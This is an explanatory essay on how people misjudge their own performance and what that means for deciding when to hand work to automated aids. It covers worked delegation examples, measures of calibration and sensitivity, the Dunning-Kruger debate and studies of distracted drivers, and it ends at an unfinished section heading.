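# How People Misjudge Their Own Performance, and What That Means for Working with Automation

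## What does a person need to know to ask for help, or to stop it, at the right time?

Many automated systems let the person using them decide when the machine helps. Suppose an operator at an air-defence console has to label each approaching aircraft as friendly or hostile. One button has a computer label the aircraft on the screen, and another returns the job to the operator. If the operator uses the computer too rarely, some aircraft will get a wrong label that the computer would have got right. If the operator leaves it running too long, it will mislabel some aircraft that the operator would have labelled correctly. Nobody supervises these choices, so the result depends on whether the operator can tell, for each aircraft, who would do better.

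An *aid* is any automated system that does part of a person's task or advises on it, such as an autopilot or an AI assistant. A person and an aid that share a task and can pass parts of it to each other form a *human-automation team*. *Delegation* means handing an item or subtask to the other member of the team.

With *adaptable automation*, only the person can switch the automation on or off or change its level. *What to Automate* (2013) gives the aircraft autopilot as an example, since the pilot can change its level at any time. Experimenters often use something simpler. In one experiment in *A Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System*, Bailey, Scerbo and colleagues gave half of the participants a button that put a tracking task under automatic control for ten seconds. *Adaptive automation* can change its own level of help during the task. An adaptive version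 of the air-defence console might take over some of the labelling by itself once the screen filled up.

To use the two buttons well, the operator needs a *self-judgement*, an estimate of how well they did, are doing or will do on the task. Self-judgement is part of *metacognition*, which means monitoring one's own thinking and performance and acting on what one notices. Either step can fail. An operator may not notice that the labels are getting worse, or may notice and still not press the button.

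Self-judgements go wrong in two ways that matter for delegation. The first is *bias*, the average gap between self-judgement and actual performance. An operator who expects to get 90 out of 100 aircraft right but gets 70 right has a bias of 20 points. A positive bias is called *overconfidence*, though the word has other meanings too. Moore and Healy, in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, distinguish overestimating one's own performance from believing that one is better than other people and from being too sure that one's beliefs are accurate. Of these, only overestimation counts as bias here.

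*Sensitivity* is how well a person's self-judgement separates the occasions when they do well from those when they do badly. Suppose two operators each get 70% of aircraft right. The first puts their chance of being right at 70% for every aircraft. The second puts it at 90% for the clear ones and 50% for the murky ones, and is correct about both. Neither is biased, but only the second knows which aircraft to hand over. Psychologists have formal measures of both bias and sensitivity, but the plain definitions are enough to show how each affects a team's results.

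### Where the question came from

In the years after the Second World War, specialists in human factors (the discipline that fits machines and jobs to people) mostly treated the division of labour between people and machines as something a designer settles once. They usually used a list, modelled on Paul Fitts's from 1951, of what people do better and what machines do better. In *Human-Automation Interaction Research*, Hancock, Jagacinski and colleagues (2013) trace the idea of changing this division during the work back to the computer scientist J. C. R. Licklider in 1960. Hancock credits the engineer William Rouse with the first systematic attempt at this in behavioural terms.

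Rouse called the idea *adaptive aiding* and set out a framework for it in 1988. *Specification of Adaptive Aiding Systems* (Andes and Rouse, 1992) restates it and explains the motive. Most aids of the time were either never fielded or fielded but never used. Rouse blamed rigid design, in which designers computerised whatever they could and left the rest to people. An adaptive aid changes what kind of help it gives, and whether it helps at all, to suit the task and the operator's needs.

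The framework consists of six questions for the designer: what the system adapts to, who adapts it, when, by what methods, on what basis, and how the person and the aid communicate about it. Andes and Rouse give three possible answers to the question of who adapts the system. The designer can fit it to a class of users in advance. Users can adapt it themselves, as when they adjust a car's mirrors or choose an autopilot mode. The aid should adapt it when users are unlikely to notice that a change is needed or could not make the change themselves.

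The problem with self-judgement was known from the start. One of Andes and Rouse's tentative principles is that users can think they perform better than they do, so an aid may have to be much better than its users before they accept it. They add that how far users can be trusted to do the adapting may depend on their mental models of the aid and of themselves. They acknowledged that the evidence was thin.

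Some of that evidence came from *Studies of dynamic task allocation in an aerial search environment* (Morris, Rouse and Ward, 1988). Participants identified visual targets while doing a tracking task, with a computer aid available for the targets. In one condition, they decided when the aid took over. In another, a program controlled this using models of human performance. Participants did better overall with the automatic arrangement but preferred the manual one.

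The terms "adaptable" and "adaptive" came later. Bailey and colleagues use a taxonomy that Scerbo published in 2001, in which the user initiates changes in an adaptable system, and both the user and the system can initiate them in an adaptive one. *Toward a Characterization of Adaptive Systems* (Feigh, Dorneich and Hayes, 2012) credits the distinction to Oppermann's work from 1994. Usage still varies. *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems* (Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo, 2007) reserves "adaptive" for automation that starts without explicit input from the operator. In Scerbo's broader sense, an adaptive console can keep both of the operator's buttons and still act when nobody presses them.

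Parasuraman and colleagues describe a trade-off between letting the system invoke the automation, which the operator may find unpredictable, and letting the operator invoke it, which adds the work of deciding. Nobody has settled which is worse. In a 2025 study, *Maybe adaptive (not adaptable) automation in production*, Berretta, Tausch and Glogowski had 27 people assemble gearboxes with a robot whose speed was fixed, adjusted itself to how near the person was, or changed at the press of a button. People worked fastest and were more absorbed in the work with the self-adjusting robot. With the buttons, they had a stronger sense of autonomy but also faced higher task demands. The sample was small, and the researchers did not conclude that any one design was better in general. They also cite a 2022 review by Gloria Calhoun, who argued for adaptable designs, which the operator adjusts, and found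 about ten times as many publications on adaptive ones, which adjust themselves.

### The comparison behind both buttons

Whoever presses it, the button that calls the aid ought to follow a simple rule. Write *a* for the aid's expected accuracy on an item, *p* for the person's own expected accuracy on the same item, and *c* for the cost of using the aid, in the same units. Hand the item over when

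*a* − *c* > *p*

and otherwise keep it. What makes delegation worthwhile is that *p* and *a* move relative to each other from one item to the next. If the person were always better, or the aid always were, a designer could fix the allocation in advance and dispense with the buttons. Andes and Rouse make the same point when they name large variations in the relative abilities of users and aids as the central reason for adaptation.

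Asking for help takes input, time and attention, as Feigh and colleagues note, and this burden is easy to underrate. Andes and Rouse warn that the overhead of explicit communication can exceed the benefit of the aid. The burden can also be greatest at the worst moment. Parasuraman and colleagues cite the aviation psychologist Earl Wiener's example of a crew that must reprogram the flight management computer during the last minutes of descent because air traffic control has changed the runway. An operator who declines help at such a moment may be right to do so.

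However, the operator can only estimate *a* and *p*. An error in the estimate of *a* is a mistake about the machine, which people can correct by looking at the machine's record. Operators who misjudge *p* are wrong about themselves, and they are also the ones who would have to notice the error.

The operator should use the same comparison to decide when to stop the aid, dismissing it when *p* exceeds *a* − *c*. But *p* is harder to estimate while the aid is working. An operator working alone has at least some evidence, such as a missed target or a growing queue. When the aid is working, the labels on the screen are the aid's, and the operator has to imagine how they would have done without it. Their last direct evidence may be weeks old, and Feigh and colleagues count loss of skill among the known effects of using automation too often, so an estimate from memory could easily be too high.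 Feigh and colleagues also note that earlier writers had said much less about when to disengage automation than about when to engage it.

That gap matters for one of the arrangements that Andes and Rouse favour. To stop person and machine from passing a task back and forth, they suggest that the aid decide when to take over a task and the user decide when to take it back. This lets users feel in charge, but it leaves them with the harder of the two judgements, which is when to take the task back.

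### A worked example

Suppose an operator has to label aircraft as friendly or hostile, and asking an aid for help has no downside. The aid labels 75% of aircraft correctly, whether they are easy or hard. The operator gets 90% right on the easy half and 50% on the hard half, which is no better than guessing.

The operator alone scores 90% on the easy half of the aircraft and 50% on the hard half, for an average of 70%. The aid alone scores 75%. If the operator sorts the aircraft correctly, keeping the easy half and handing over the hard half, the team averages 90% and 75% to score 82.5%, which is better than either could do alone.

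Now suppose the operator is biased and overrates their own accuracy by 30 percentage points on every aircraft, up to a maximum of 100%. They expect to get 100% of the easy half right and 80% of the hard half. Both figures exceed the aid's 75%, so by the rule they never delegate, and the team scores 70%, the same as the operator would alone. The operator still has a good deal of sensitivity, since they know which aircraft are harder, but this doesn't help because even their lower estimate is above the aid's accuracy.

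An operator with no sensitivity cannot tell easy aircraft from hard ones, so if they hand over half, the half is random. The team then scores 72.5%, midway between the operator's 70% and the aid's 75%, and worse than the aid alone. If the operator at least knew that their own average was below the aid's, they would hand over everything and score 75%. In this case, sensitivity is worth the remaining 7.5 points, from 75% to 82.5%.

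If the aid is instead right on 95% of aircraft, it is more accurate than the operator even on the easy half, so the best policy is to hand over everything and score 95%. The operator who overrates themselves by 30 points still keeps the easy half, where they expect to score 100%, but now hands over the hard half, where they expect only 80%. Together, the operator and the aid score 92.5%.

| How the operator delegates | Aid right on 75% | Aid right on 95% |
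|---|---|---|
| Keeps everything | 70% | 70% |
| Hands over everything | 75% | 95% |
| Hands over only the hard half | 82.5% | 92.5% |
| Hands over a random half | 72.5% | 82.5% |
| Overrates self by 30 points, then follows the rule | 70% | 92.5% |

The same overconfidence lowers accuracy by 12.5 points with the weaker aid and 2.5 points with the stronger one. The loss is the share of aircraft that the wrong party handles, multiplied by the accuracy gap between the operator and the aid on those aircraft. With the weaker aid, the operator wrongly keeps the hard half of the aircraft, where the gap is 25 points. With the stronger aid, the operator wrongly keeps the easy half, where the gap is 5 points.

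Overconfidence can still do harm when the aid is good. An operator who overrates themselves by 50 points expects to score 100% on everything, so they delegate nothing and lose 25 points with the stronger aid, twice what they lose with the weaker one. But with the stronger aid, a self-judgement has to be further off before it does serious damage. This doesn't help an operator who delegates at random, whose loss against the best policy rises from 10 points with the weaker aid to 12.5 with the stronger one.

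Bias also lowers accuracy only once it passes a threshold. With the 75% aid, an operator who overrates themselves by less than 25 points loses no accuracy, because their estimate for the hard half stays below 75. Past that point they lose the full 12.5 points at once. An operator who underrates themselves by more than 15 points stops trusting themselves with the easy half, hands over everything and ends at 75%. A self-estimate can be far off and still lead to the right decision, as long as it falls on the correct side of the aid's accuracy.

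This is why it matters that the example adds the same 30 points to both halves. Moore and Healy report that people overestimate their performance on difficult tasks and underestimate it on easy ones. If the same held for easy and hard aircraft within one task, an operator might expect 80% on the easy half and 60% on the hard half. Both estimates would be off by ten points, but the operator would still delegate perfectly.

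Whether an operator should ask for help also depends on the effort of asking. If that effort outweighs a 25-point gain in accuracy, the operator whose aid is 75% accurate should never ask, and the overconfident operator makes the right choice by accident in not asking.

Other simplifying assumptions also make the rule look better than it is. One is that the operator knows how good the aid is and acts on the comparison, when in practice many people may just like doing the work themselves. Another is that every error counts the same, although firing on a friendly aircraft and letting a hostile one through are rarely equally bad. A third is that the operator's accuracy on one aircraft does not depend on what came before or on who controls the aid. Morris and colleagues found that the need for the aid depended on earlier states of the task as well as the current one, and that people performed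 better even while working unaided if an aid was available, but only when they were in charge of calling it. Letting operators decide when to call the aid may therefore raise *p* itself, which is an argument for adaptable automation that the table does not capture.

The aid's flat 75% is the least realistic figure in the example. *Human and Computer Task Allocation in Air Defense Systems* (Chinnis, Cohen and Bresnick, 1985) reports a small pilot experiment on much the same job, in which novices labelled simulated aircraft as friend or hostile. The computer used four of five imperfect cues and the operator had to work out the fifth, so the computer was weak where its four cues conflicted, and there a person could add something. When few aircraft came in, every arrangement that let people take part beat the computer alone, including one in which operators could overrule its labels at will.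 When many came in, the team kept the full benefit only if the computer picked out the doubtful aircraft and sent the operator to those. The example also assumes that comparing *a* with *p* for every aircraft takes no time or attention, and a busy operator has little of either to spare.

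## How is the accuracy of self-judgement measured, and how much of the error is real?

The worked example took the operator's errors as known. Researchers find such errors in real people by comparing their self-judgements with their results. Some ask for a confidence rating after every item, such as how likely the last label is to be right. Others ask for one estimate of the whole task, such as how many labels were right. Only ratings of single items can show whether a person knows which aircraft to hand over, but most of the famous findings come from whole-task estimates, which are quicker to collect.

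### The measures

Suppose three operators label the same twenty aircraft, ten clear and ten murky. Each labels nine of the clear ones and five of the murky ones correctly, so each scores 14 out of 20, or 70%. After labelling each aircraft, they state the probability that their label was right. Ana says 70% every time. Ben says 90% for the clear aircraft and 50% for the murky ones. Cara can tell clear from murky as well as Ben can, but she overrates herself and says 100% for the clear aircraft and 80% for the murky ones.

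*Mean signed error* measures bias by subtracting the share of answers that are right from average confidence. Ana, Ben and Cara each got 70% of their answers right. Ana and Ben both average 70% confidence, so their error is zero. Cara averages 90%, so hers is +20 points. The same subtraction works for a whole-task estimate. Because positive and negative errors cancel, a group can have a mean error of zero even if everyone in it misjudges their own performance.

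A *calibration curve* plots the share of right answers at each level of stated confidence. Koch (2026), in *Beyond the Steeper Curve*, gives the usual standard: a person who reports 70% confidence across many judgements should be right about 70% of the time. Ben meets it at both of his levels. Cara's points fall below the line, since she is right 90% of the time when she says 100% and 50% of the time when she says 80%. Ana is perfectly calibrated too, although her ratings are useless for choosing which aircraft to hand over. (Some driving researchers use "calibration" for a correlation, which is a different quantity.)

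The *Brier score* is the average of

(*c* − *y*)²

where *c* is the stated probability of being right and *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. On the clear aircraft, Ben's nine right answers cost 0.01 each and his one wrong answer costs 0.81. His murky aircraft cost 0.25 each. The total is 3.4, or 0.17 per aircraft. Ana scores 0.21 and Cara 0.22, so Cara does slightly worse than Ana even though only Cara could sort the aircraft. The Brier score mixes bias and sensitivity, and a researcher who reports nothing else cannot tell which one caused a bad result.

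The *area under the curve*, or AUC, measures sensitivity alone. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer got a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Ben has 14 right answers and 6 wrong ones, which makes 84 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has the higher rating in 45 pairs, the two tie in 34, and the wrong answer has the higher rating in 5. His AUC is (45 + 17) / 84, or 0.74. Cara's is the same, because her ratings put the aircraft in the same order. Ana's is 0.5, the value expected by chance.

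| | Ana | Ben | Cara |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence on clear / murky aircraft | 70% / 70% | 90% / 50% | 100% / 80% |
| Mean signed error (bias) | 0 | 0 | +20 points |
| Brier score (both) | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| AUC (sensitivity) | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.74 |

Li and Steyvers (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, give a formula for the case where the ratings for right and wrong answers follow two bell curves of equal spread. If *d* is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations, then

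AUC = Φ(*d* / √2)

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. A distance of one standard deviation gives an AUC of 0.76.

Their paper is about the confidence of AI systems, but one of its points also applies to people. An engineer can often correct poor calibration afterwards by rescaling the ratings, whereas poor sensitivity usually requires changes to the system itself. If a designer knew that Cara's ratings were too high by a steady amount, the console could lower them to resemble Ben's. But no adjustment to Ana's ratings will reveal which aircraft are murky. Li and Steyvers also show that a team can be more accurate with a less accurate aid if that aid's confidence better separates its right answers from its wrong ones. They confirmed this in an experiment where 110 people judged which colour of dot was most common.

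AUC has a drawback, which is that it depends on how good the person is at the task. Someone with little information about an aircraft also has little information about whether they labelled it correctly. McIntosh, Moore and colleagues (2022), in *Skill and self-knowledge*, explain a measure that deals with this, called *meta-d′*. It builds on *d′*, which measures how well a person tells two kinds of item apart:

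*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*FA*)

Here *H* is the share of hostile aircraft that the operator calls hostile, *FA* is the share of friendly aircraft that the operator calls hostile, and *z* converts a share into standard deviations on a bell curve. If *H* is 70% and *FA* is 30%, *d′* is about 1.05. The researcher then measures how well the confidence ratings separate right labels from wrong ones. Meta-d′ is the *d′* that would produce that separation in someone with perfect insight into the information behind their own answers. It has no one-line formula, so researchers use software to fit it.

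If the operator's *d′* is 1.05 and their meta-d′ is 0.84, their ratings use 80% (0.84 / 1.05) of the information behind the labels. McIntosh and colleagues call this ratio *metacognitive efficiency*. A more skilled operator with a *d′* of 1.68 and a meta-d′ of 1.18 would be better at spotting their own errors, but would have an efficiency of only 70%. Meta-d′ matters more for deciding what to hand over, while efficiency shows whether the person's trouble lies in judging themselves or in doing the task.

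The last common measure is the *correlation* between estimated and actual performance across people. Suppose three operators get 60, 70 and 80 aircraft right and guess 80, 90 and 100. The correlation is a perfect 1, although everyone is 20 too high. If they guess 75, 60 and 75 instead, the average error is zero and so is the correlation. A correlation therefore does not measure bias. It measures one kind of sensitivity, whether better operators know that they are better, but not whether an individual operator can tell a murky aircraft from a clear one.

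### The Dunning-Kruger effect

The best-known study of self-judgement is Kruger and Dunning's *Unskilled and Unaware of It* (1999). They tested four groups of Cornell undergraduates. One group of 65 rated how funny 30 jokes were, and the researchers compared their ratings with professional comedians'. The other groups took a 20-question logic test (45 students), a 20-question grammar test (84) and a set of ten logic puzzles about cards (140). The joke raters estimated how their sense of humour ranked against other students', as a percentile. The others estimated how their ability and their score ranked, and how many questions they had got right. Kruger and Dunning then split each group into quarters by score.

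| Test | Quarter | Actual rank | Estimated rank | Actual score | Estimated score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic (of 20) | Bottom | 12 | 62 | 9.6 | 14.2 |
| | Top | 86 | 68 | 16.9 | 14.0 |
| Grammar (of 20) | Bottom | 10 | 61 | 9.2 | 12.9 |
| | Top | 89 | 70 | 16.4 | 16.9 |
| Card puzzles (of 10) | Bottom | 13 | 53 | 0.3 | 5.5 |
| | Top | 90 | 79 | 10 | just under 9 |

The ranks made the study famous, but they also make the error look much larger than the scores do (Fortune, 2023). An operator deciding whether to call an aid needs to know their own accuracy, not their rank among colleagues. In the logic test, the bottom quarter overestimated their scores by 4.6 questions, which is still a large bias of 23 percentage points. But participants as a whole were almost unbiased, with an average guess of 13.3 and an average score of 12.9.

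Kruger and Dunning's explanation is that unskilled people lack the knowledge they need to notice their own mistakes. For example, writing a grammatical sentence takes the same knowledge as spotting an ungrammatical one. Two follow-ups supported this explanation. When students from the grammar study graded five other students' tests, the bottom quarter's grades correlated with the true scores at 0.37 and the top quarter's at 0.66. After seeing those tests, the top quarter raised their estimates of their own rank, but the bottom quarter did not lower theirs.

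In the card-puzzle study, half the students got a ten-minute lesson on solving the puzzles and then marked their own earlier answers as right or wrong. In the bottom quarter, students who had the lesson marked an average of 9.3 out of 10 answers correctly, compared with 3.5 for those who had not. The average estimate of their own score fell from 5.3 to 1.0 among students who had the lesson and rose from 5.8 to 6.3 among those who had not.

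The lesson clearly worked, but these students had got almost every puzzle wrong, and teaching them the method comes close to giving them the answers. The result supports the claim that people need to know a subject to mark their own work in it. It is weaker evidence that unskilled people have some further difficulty judging themselves.

### The same pattern without a deficit

Suppose that everyone, skilled or not, judges themselves in the same way. On average people place themselves at the 60th percentile, and their estimates rise by 0.3 points for each point of true rank:

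estimate = 60 + 0.3 × (true rank − 50)

The bottom quarter, with an average rank of 12.5, guess about 49, which is 36 points too high. The top quarter, with an average rank of 87.5, guess about 71, which is 16 points too low. These errors appear even though everyone in the example is equally good at self-judgement.

These numbers are close to real ones. In the card-puzzle study, the average estimate was the 61st percentile. Estimates rose from the 53rd to the 79th percentile as true rank rose from the 13th to the 90th, or about a third of a point for each point of true rank.

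Kruger and Dunning had anticipated part of this objection. They accepted that extreme scores tend to go with less extreme estimates, but argued that this should produce equal errors at both ends, whereas the bottom quarter's error was nearly four times the top quarter's. The example shows why that reply is inadequate. When estimates rise more slowly than scores, people at the bottom overestimate themselves and people at the top underestimate themselves. General optimism then increases the error at the bottom and reduces it at the top. Krueger and Mueller made this argument in 2002, according to the history in *A Statistical Explanation of the Dunning–Kruger Effect* (Magnus and Peresetsky, 2022). Ackerman and colleagues later found much the same pattern in simulated data in which knowledge and self-rating correlated at only 0.19.

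The slope still needs explaining, and it could be shallow for two quite different reasons.

A noisy test can make people seem to misjudge themselves when they don't. A score mixes skill with luck, and the people with the lowest scores had worse luck than average. Suppose 70% of the variation in scores comes from lasting skill, and everyone knows their own skill exactly. People who score 10 points below average are then, on average, only 7 points below average in skill. When they report their skill accurately, they appear to overestimate themselves by 3 points. This effect of the test gets worse if researchers use the same score to sort people into quarters and to calculate their errors.

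The other explanation is poor self-knowledge, in which case the error is real. People may have only a vague idea of how they did, and so give an answer near some comfortable default whether they did well or badly.

Magnus and Peresetsky add that the ends of the scale can also help produce the Dunning-Kruger pattern, because a student heading for 97 out of 100 has little room to guess too high and plenty to guess too low. They had 665 economics students in Moscow predict their statistics grade halfway through the exam, with a bonus point for predictions within three points of the grade. A model with only random error and limits at the ends reproduced the pattern, which they concluded is a statistical artefact. But the version that came closest to the data assumed errors with a standard deviation of about 30 points, more than twice the students' actual 13. Even if the model fit perfectly, the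 random errors would still be real. A student who expects 53 and gets 40 has misjudged something, although some of the error is excusable because the students had not yet seen the second half of the exam.

Their data also fit the pattern Moore and Healy described for hard and easy tasks. In 2017, when the average grade was 33, students overestimated by about 5 points. In the other three years, when the averages were between 41 and 43, they underestimated by about 3 or 4 points.

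### Are the unskilled worse at judging themselves?

Kruger and Dunning first answered Krueger and Mueller by reanalysing their original data, and argued that regression to the mean did not adequately explain the results. Ehrlinger (2008), co-written with Dunning, Kruger and others, reported new studies that extended the work to more realistic settings and corrected for measurement error. The team still thought their own explanation was the best.

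Gignac and Zajenkowski (2020), in *The Dunning-Kruger effect is (mostly) a statistical artefact*, tested self-estimates of intelligence without comparing quarters of the test-takers. If people with low ability are worse at judging themselves, their self-estimates should scatter more widely around the overall trend, or the trend should bend. They found much less support for the effect than Kruger and Dunning had, and people misjudged themselves by about the same amount at every level of ability. Hiller (2023), in *Comment on Gignac and Zajenkowski*, objects that they converted self-ratings to IQ points in equal steps, although IQ follows a bell curve, and that this may have hidden a real difference between people of low and high ability.

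Jansen, Rafferty and Griffiths (2021), in *A rational model of the Dunning–Kruger effect supports insensitivity to evidence*, reran the grammar and logic tests online with a far larger sample, about 3,500 people per test. They compared two models in which people start with a belief about their ability and update it by judging, sometimes wrongly, which of their answers were right. The first model gives everyone the same error rate in these judgements, while the second lets the rate fall as the score rises. Both can produce the familiar pattern, and they look almost the same when people are plotted in quarters by score, but with this many people the second model fitted better on both tests.

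This is the best evidence for Kruger and Dunning's view, but it suggests only a modest difference. In the best-fitting grammar model, someone with no right answers would misjudge 45% of their answers, and someone with a perfect score would misjudge 35%. In the logic model, the rates were 50% and 35%. Tossing a coin would give 50%, so even the best performers in these models are poor judges of their own answers. Jansen and colleagues also inferred these rates indirectly, from one estimate per person, and they note that changing how firmly people hold their starting belief has similar effects in the model.

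McIntosh and colleagues measured the item-by-item judgements directly. They gave 151 students and graduates 48 visual puzzles to establish their skill, then another 90 with a confidence rating after each. Because skill was measured on separate puzzles, bad luck on the main test could not create the pattern. The pattern still appeared, with a correlation between skill and overestimation of −0.57 for ranks and −0.43 for scores. Weaker students were also worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones, as Jansen and colleagues had found. But their efficiency was no lower than anyone else's, and they were less confident than the stronger students. The overestimation was driven almost entirely by the low scores themselves.

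Despite their titles, the two studies agree that people who are bad at a task have less information to use when they judge their own answers. McIntosh and colleagues show that this follows from being bad at the task and does not explain the inflated estimates. Their result seems stronger on this question because they measured confidence in each answer rather than inferring it, though they tested one kind of puzzle on a university sample. More recent work also tends to count against a special deficit in self-judgement. *No strong support for a Dunning–Kruger effect in creativity* (2024) draws that conclusion for both absolute and relative self-ratings.

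### How much of the error is noise?

Even if the unskilled have no special deficit, the pooled evidence shows that people do not judge themselves well, and that the error is not due only to bad tests. Zell and Krizan (2014), in *Do People Have Insight Into Their Abilities?*, combined 22 meta-analyses covering school, work, sport, medicine and other fields. The average correlation between self-rated and measured ability was 0.29. A later meta-analysis, *The capability to align estimated performance with actual performance*, found a correlation of 0.32 for estimates of performance on particular tasks.

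Noisy tests can account for only part of the weak correlation between self-estimates and scores. In McIntosh and colleagues' study, scores on the two sets of puzzles correlated at about 0.75. With a test that reliable, people who knew their own skill exactly would produce a correlation of about 0.87 (the square root of 0.75) between self-estimate and score. Test noise alone would lower the correlation to 0.29 only if the test's reliability were about 0.08, which is too low for a usable test. Ten of the meta-analyses in Zell and Krizan's review gave figures with and without a correction for measurement error, and the correction raised the average correlation from 0.27 to 0.35.

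So most of the shortfall is real, at least for the kind of question these studies ask. Many of those questions are vague, and ratings of broad skills correlated with performance at only 0.18, compared with 0.28 for specific ones. People also judged themselves more accurately on simple tasks (0.32) than on complex ones (0.20). The highest correlation, 0.63, was for language skills, where mistakes are obvious and feedback is constant. The lowest, 0.09, was for reading other people's nonverbal cues, where people rarely find out whether they were right. Ratings made after the task were barely more accurate (0.29) than ratings made before it (0.27). Zell and Krizan could not test these differences formally, and several rest on only two to four meta-analyses.

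### What a shallow slope does to delegation

Suppose a group of operators ranges from 50% to 90% accuracy, with an average of 70%. They guess 75% on average, and their guesses rise by 0.3 points for each point of true accuracy. The weakest operator then guesses 69% and the strongest 81%. If the aid is right 65% of the time, all of them think they are better than it and none of them use it, which lowers the weakest operator's accuracy by 15 points. If the aid is right 85% of the time, all of them hand over everything, including the strongest operator, who would have done better alone. The operators make different choices only if the aid's accuracy falls between 69% and 81%.

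Suppose the slope is shallow only because the test was noisy. The operator who scored 50% had bad luck, and their lasting accuracy is about 64%. They lose about one percentage point by declining an aid that is right 65% of the time. A designer who sees only the test scores and the guesses would need a second test to tell this operator from the one who loses 15 points.

This is also why the designer can leave the dispute about the unskilled to psychologists. In the first case, everyone follows the same line, and the weakest operators still lose the most because they perform furthest below the aid. A designer also can't count on the pattern staying the same once people have help. In a study that Koch describes, it flattened when people solved logic problems with a language model.

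All of this concerns people's estimates of their overall performance, but their judgements of single items can be much better. McIntosh and colleagues found that participants used about as much information in rating their confidence as in answering, even though the same people's overall estimates were far off. If that holds for other tasks, a designer will learn more about which aircraft to reassign by having operators rate their confidence in each label on the console than by asking them how the shift went.

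## How well do people notice that their own performance is getting worse?

An operator who labels 85% of aircraft correctly at the start of a shift may manage only 70% by the end, perhaps because they have taken on a second task or slept badly. An aid that is right 75% of the time would then be worth using, though it wasn't at the start. Knowing their usual accuracy isn't enough for the operator to make that switch, because they also have to notice that it has dropped. Most of the research on this comes from driving, where experimenters can deliberately impair drivers by putting them on the phone or keeping them awake, then compare the drivers' own reports with how they drove.

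### Drivers on the phone

In *Awareness of Performance Decrements Due to Distraction in Younger and Older Drivers*, Horrey, Lesch and Garabet had 40 people drive a minivan fitted with sensors around a half-mile closed track. Half were aged 18 to 34 and half 55 to 82. Five large clocks stood beside the lane, each half green and half red, with a hand that went round about every 12 seconds. Drivers had to adjust their speed to pass each clock while its hand was in the green. On some laps a traffic light changed, and they had to stop as fast as they could, before a line marked by cones.

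Each person drove for three blocks of about 15 minutes each. In one block they only drove. In the other two they also did sums, over a hand-held phone in one and a hands-free system in the other. Every seven seconds they heard a number from 1 to 9 and had to say the sum of the last two numbers, earning five cents for each correct answer. After each block they rated how well they had done at the clocks and at stopping.

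| | Driving only | Hand-held phone | Hands-free phone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clocks passed correctly | 82% | 71% | 74% |
| Time to start braking | 0.88 s | 0.96 s | 0.94 s |
| Stop-light errors | 26% | 48% | 48% |

The sums made people worse on all three measures, and the type of phone made little difference. Horrey and colleagues then calculated each driver's estimated and actual loss on each measure. For example, a driver who rated their handling of the clocks at 80 out of 100 when only driving and 60 when on the phone would have an estimated loss of 25%. If the same driver passed 37 of 45 clocks correctly without the phone and 32 with it, their actual loss would be about 14%. Comparing each rating with the driver's own baseline removes the effect of general modesty or boastfulness.

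If drivers know how badly the phone affects them, those with larger actual losses should estimate larger losses. Horrey and colleagues call such drivers well calibrated, but they computed a correlation across people. The six correlations, for three measures and two phones, ranged from −0.38 to 0.16. Five could not be distinguished from chance. The sixth, −0.38, was for stopping errors with the hands-free phone, where drivers who reported smaller losses tended to have larger ones.

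The study tests whether the drivers whose driving the phone worsened most knew that they were the most affected. A correlation does not measure bias, so the drivers may all have known that the phone made them worse.

It also tests this with rather blunt instruments. A loss is a difference between two scores, and each score has some luck in it. Subtracting one from the other removes much of what is stable about the driver and keeps the luck from both. If *r* is the reliability of each score (how closely it would match a repeat of the same test), *s* is the correlation between the two scores, and the scores vary equally, then

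reliability of the difference = (*r* − *s*) / (1 − *s*)

With respectable values such as *r* = 0.8 and *s* = 0.6, the reliability of the difference is only 0.5. If estimated and actual losses were both that unreliable, drivers with perfect insight would show a correlation of 0.5 between the two, and drivers with moderate insight (a true correlation of 0.4) would show 0.2. With 40 drivers, a correlation of 0.2 is indistinguishable from zero. The confidence interval for the clocks with the hand-held phone ran from −0.18 to 0.46, which is consistent with a fair amount of self-knowledge.

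The stopping measure was probably less reliable. The light changed on 37.5% of trials, and each block had eight laps, so a driver had only about three chances to stop per block. One unlucky stop could change a driver's error rate for that block by a third.

In the study by Horrey and colleagues, the correlation between estimated and actual losses in stopping errors was −0.91 among young men using the hands-free phone, so those who thought they were coping best tended to be coping worst. Among older men it was +0.71. Women showed no significant relationship on any measure, much as in an earlier track study by Lesch and Hancock, where women's confidence about handling distraction was barely related to how they braked. But each of these groups had only about ten people, and with the hand-held phone the correlation was 0.05 for young men and 0.30 for older men. The two phones impaired driving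 about equally, so if young men really did tend to misjudge their losses in this way, the pattern should have appeared with both. Horrey and colleagues suggest that young men may be a group to target for training, but results from about ten men and a handful of stops are weak support for that.

Their second study is less exposed to these problems. In *Dissociation between driving performance and drivers' subjective estimates of performance and workload*, Horrey, Lesch and Garabet (2009) had 41 drivers do two tasks at the wheel: mental arithmetic again, and a guessing game in which they tried to identify an object. Drivers tended to rate their driving as better during the game, which was more engaging, but it was worse. Because this result compares averages between two tasks, luck in individual scores matters much less. The drivers also misjudged which task made their driving worse, which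 is a simpler judgment than how much worse it got. If they had used their ratings to choose one of the two tasks to hand over, they would have tended to choose the wrong one.

People also misjudged their workload. They rated one of the two tasks as more demanding than the other when they did them without driving, but rated them as equally demanding when they did them while driving. Horrey and colleagues take this to mean that drivers failed to allow for the extra demands of doing two things at once.

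A driving simulator experiment also avoided difference scores, but did so by comparing two groups. One hundred undergraduates drove about eight kilometres of simulated city streets with a dozen hazards, such as a pedestrian half hidden by parked vehicles. Half of them talked to a friend or relative on a hands-free phone. An experimenter counted each driver's errors on a checklist. Afterwards, the drivers filled in the same checklist from memory and rated how safely they had driven.

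The drivers on the phone made more serious errors than those without one. Their average recall was accurate, at 5.86 errors remembered and 5.80 made, but individual drivers were more or less guessing. The correlation between the errors a driver made and the errors that driver remembered was only 0.05, compared with 0.40 among drivers without a phone. Drivers without a phone also rated their driving as less safe when they had made more serious errors (a correlation of −0.37), but among drivers on the phone this relationship disappeared or even reversed (+0.25). The difference between the two groups' correlations was statistically significant for the safety ratings, but not quite for the remembered errors.

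Yet the drivers on the phone rated their driving as much less safe than the other group rated theirs. They knew that something was wrong but could not say how much was wrong in their own case. Since they did not remember more errors than the other group, they probably based their ratings on the common belief that phones are dangerous rather than on watching themselves drive.

### Predicting the cost of a second task

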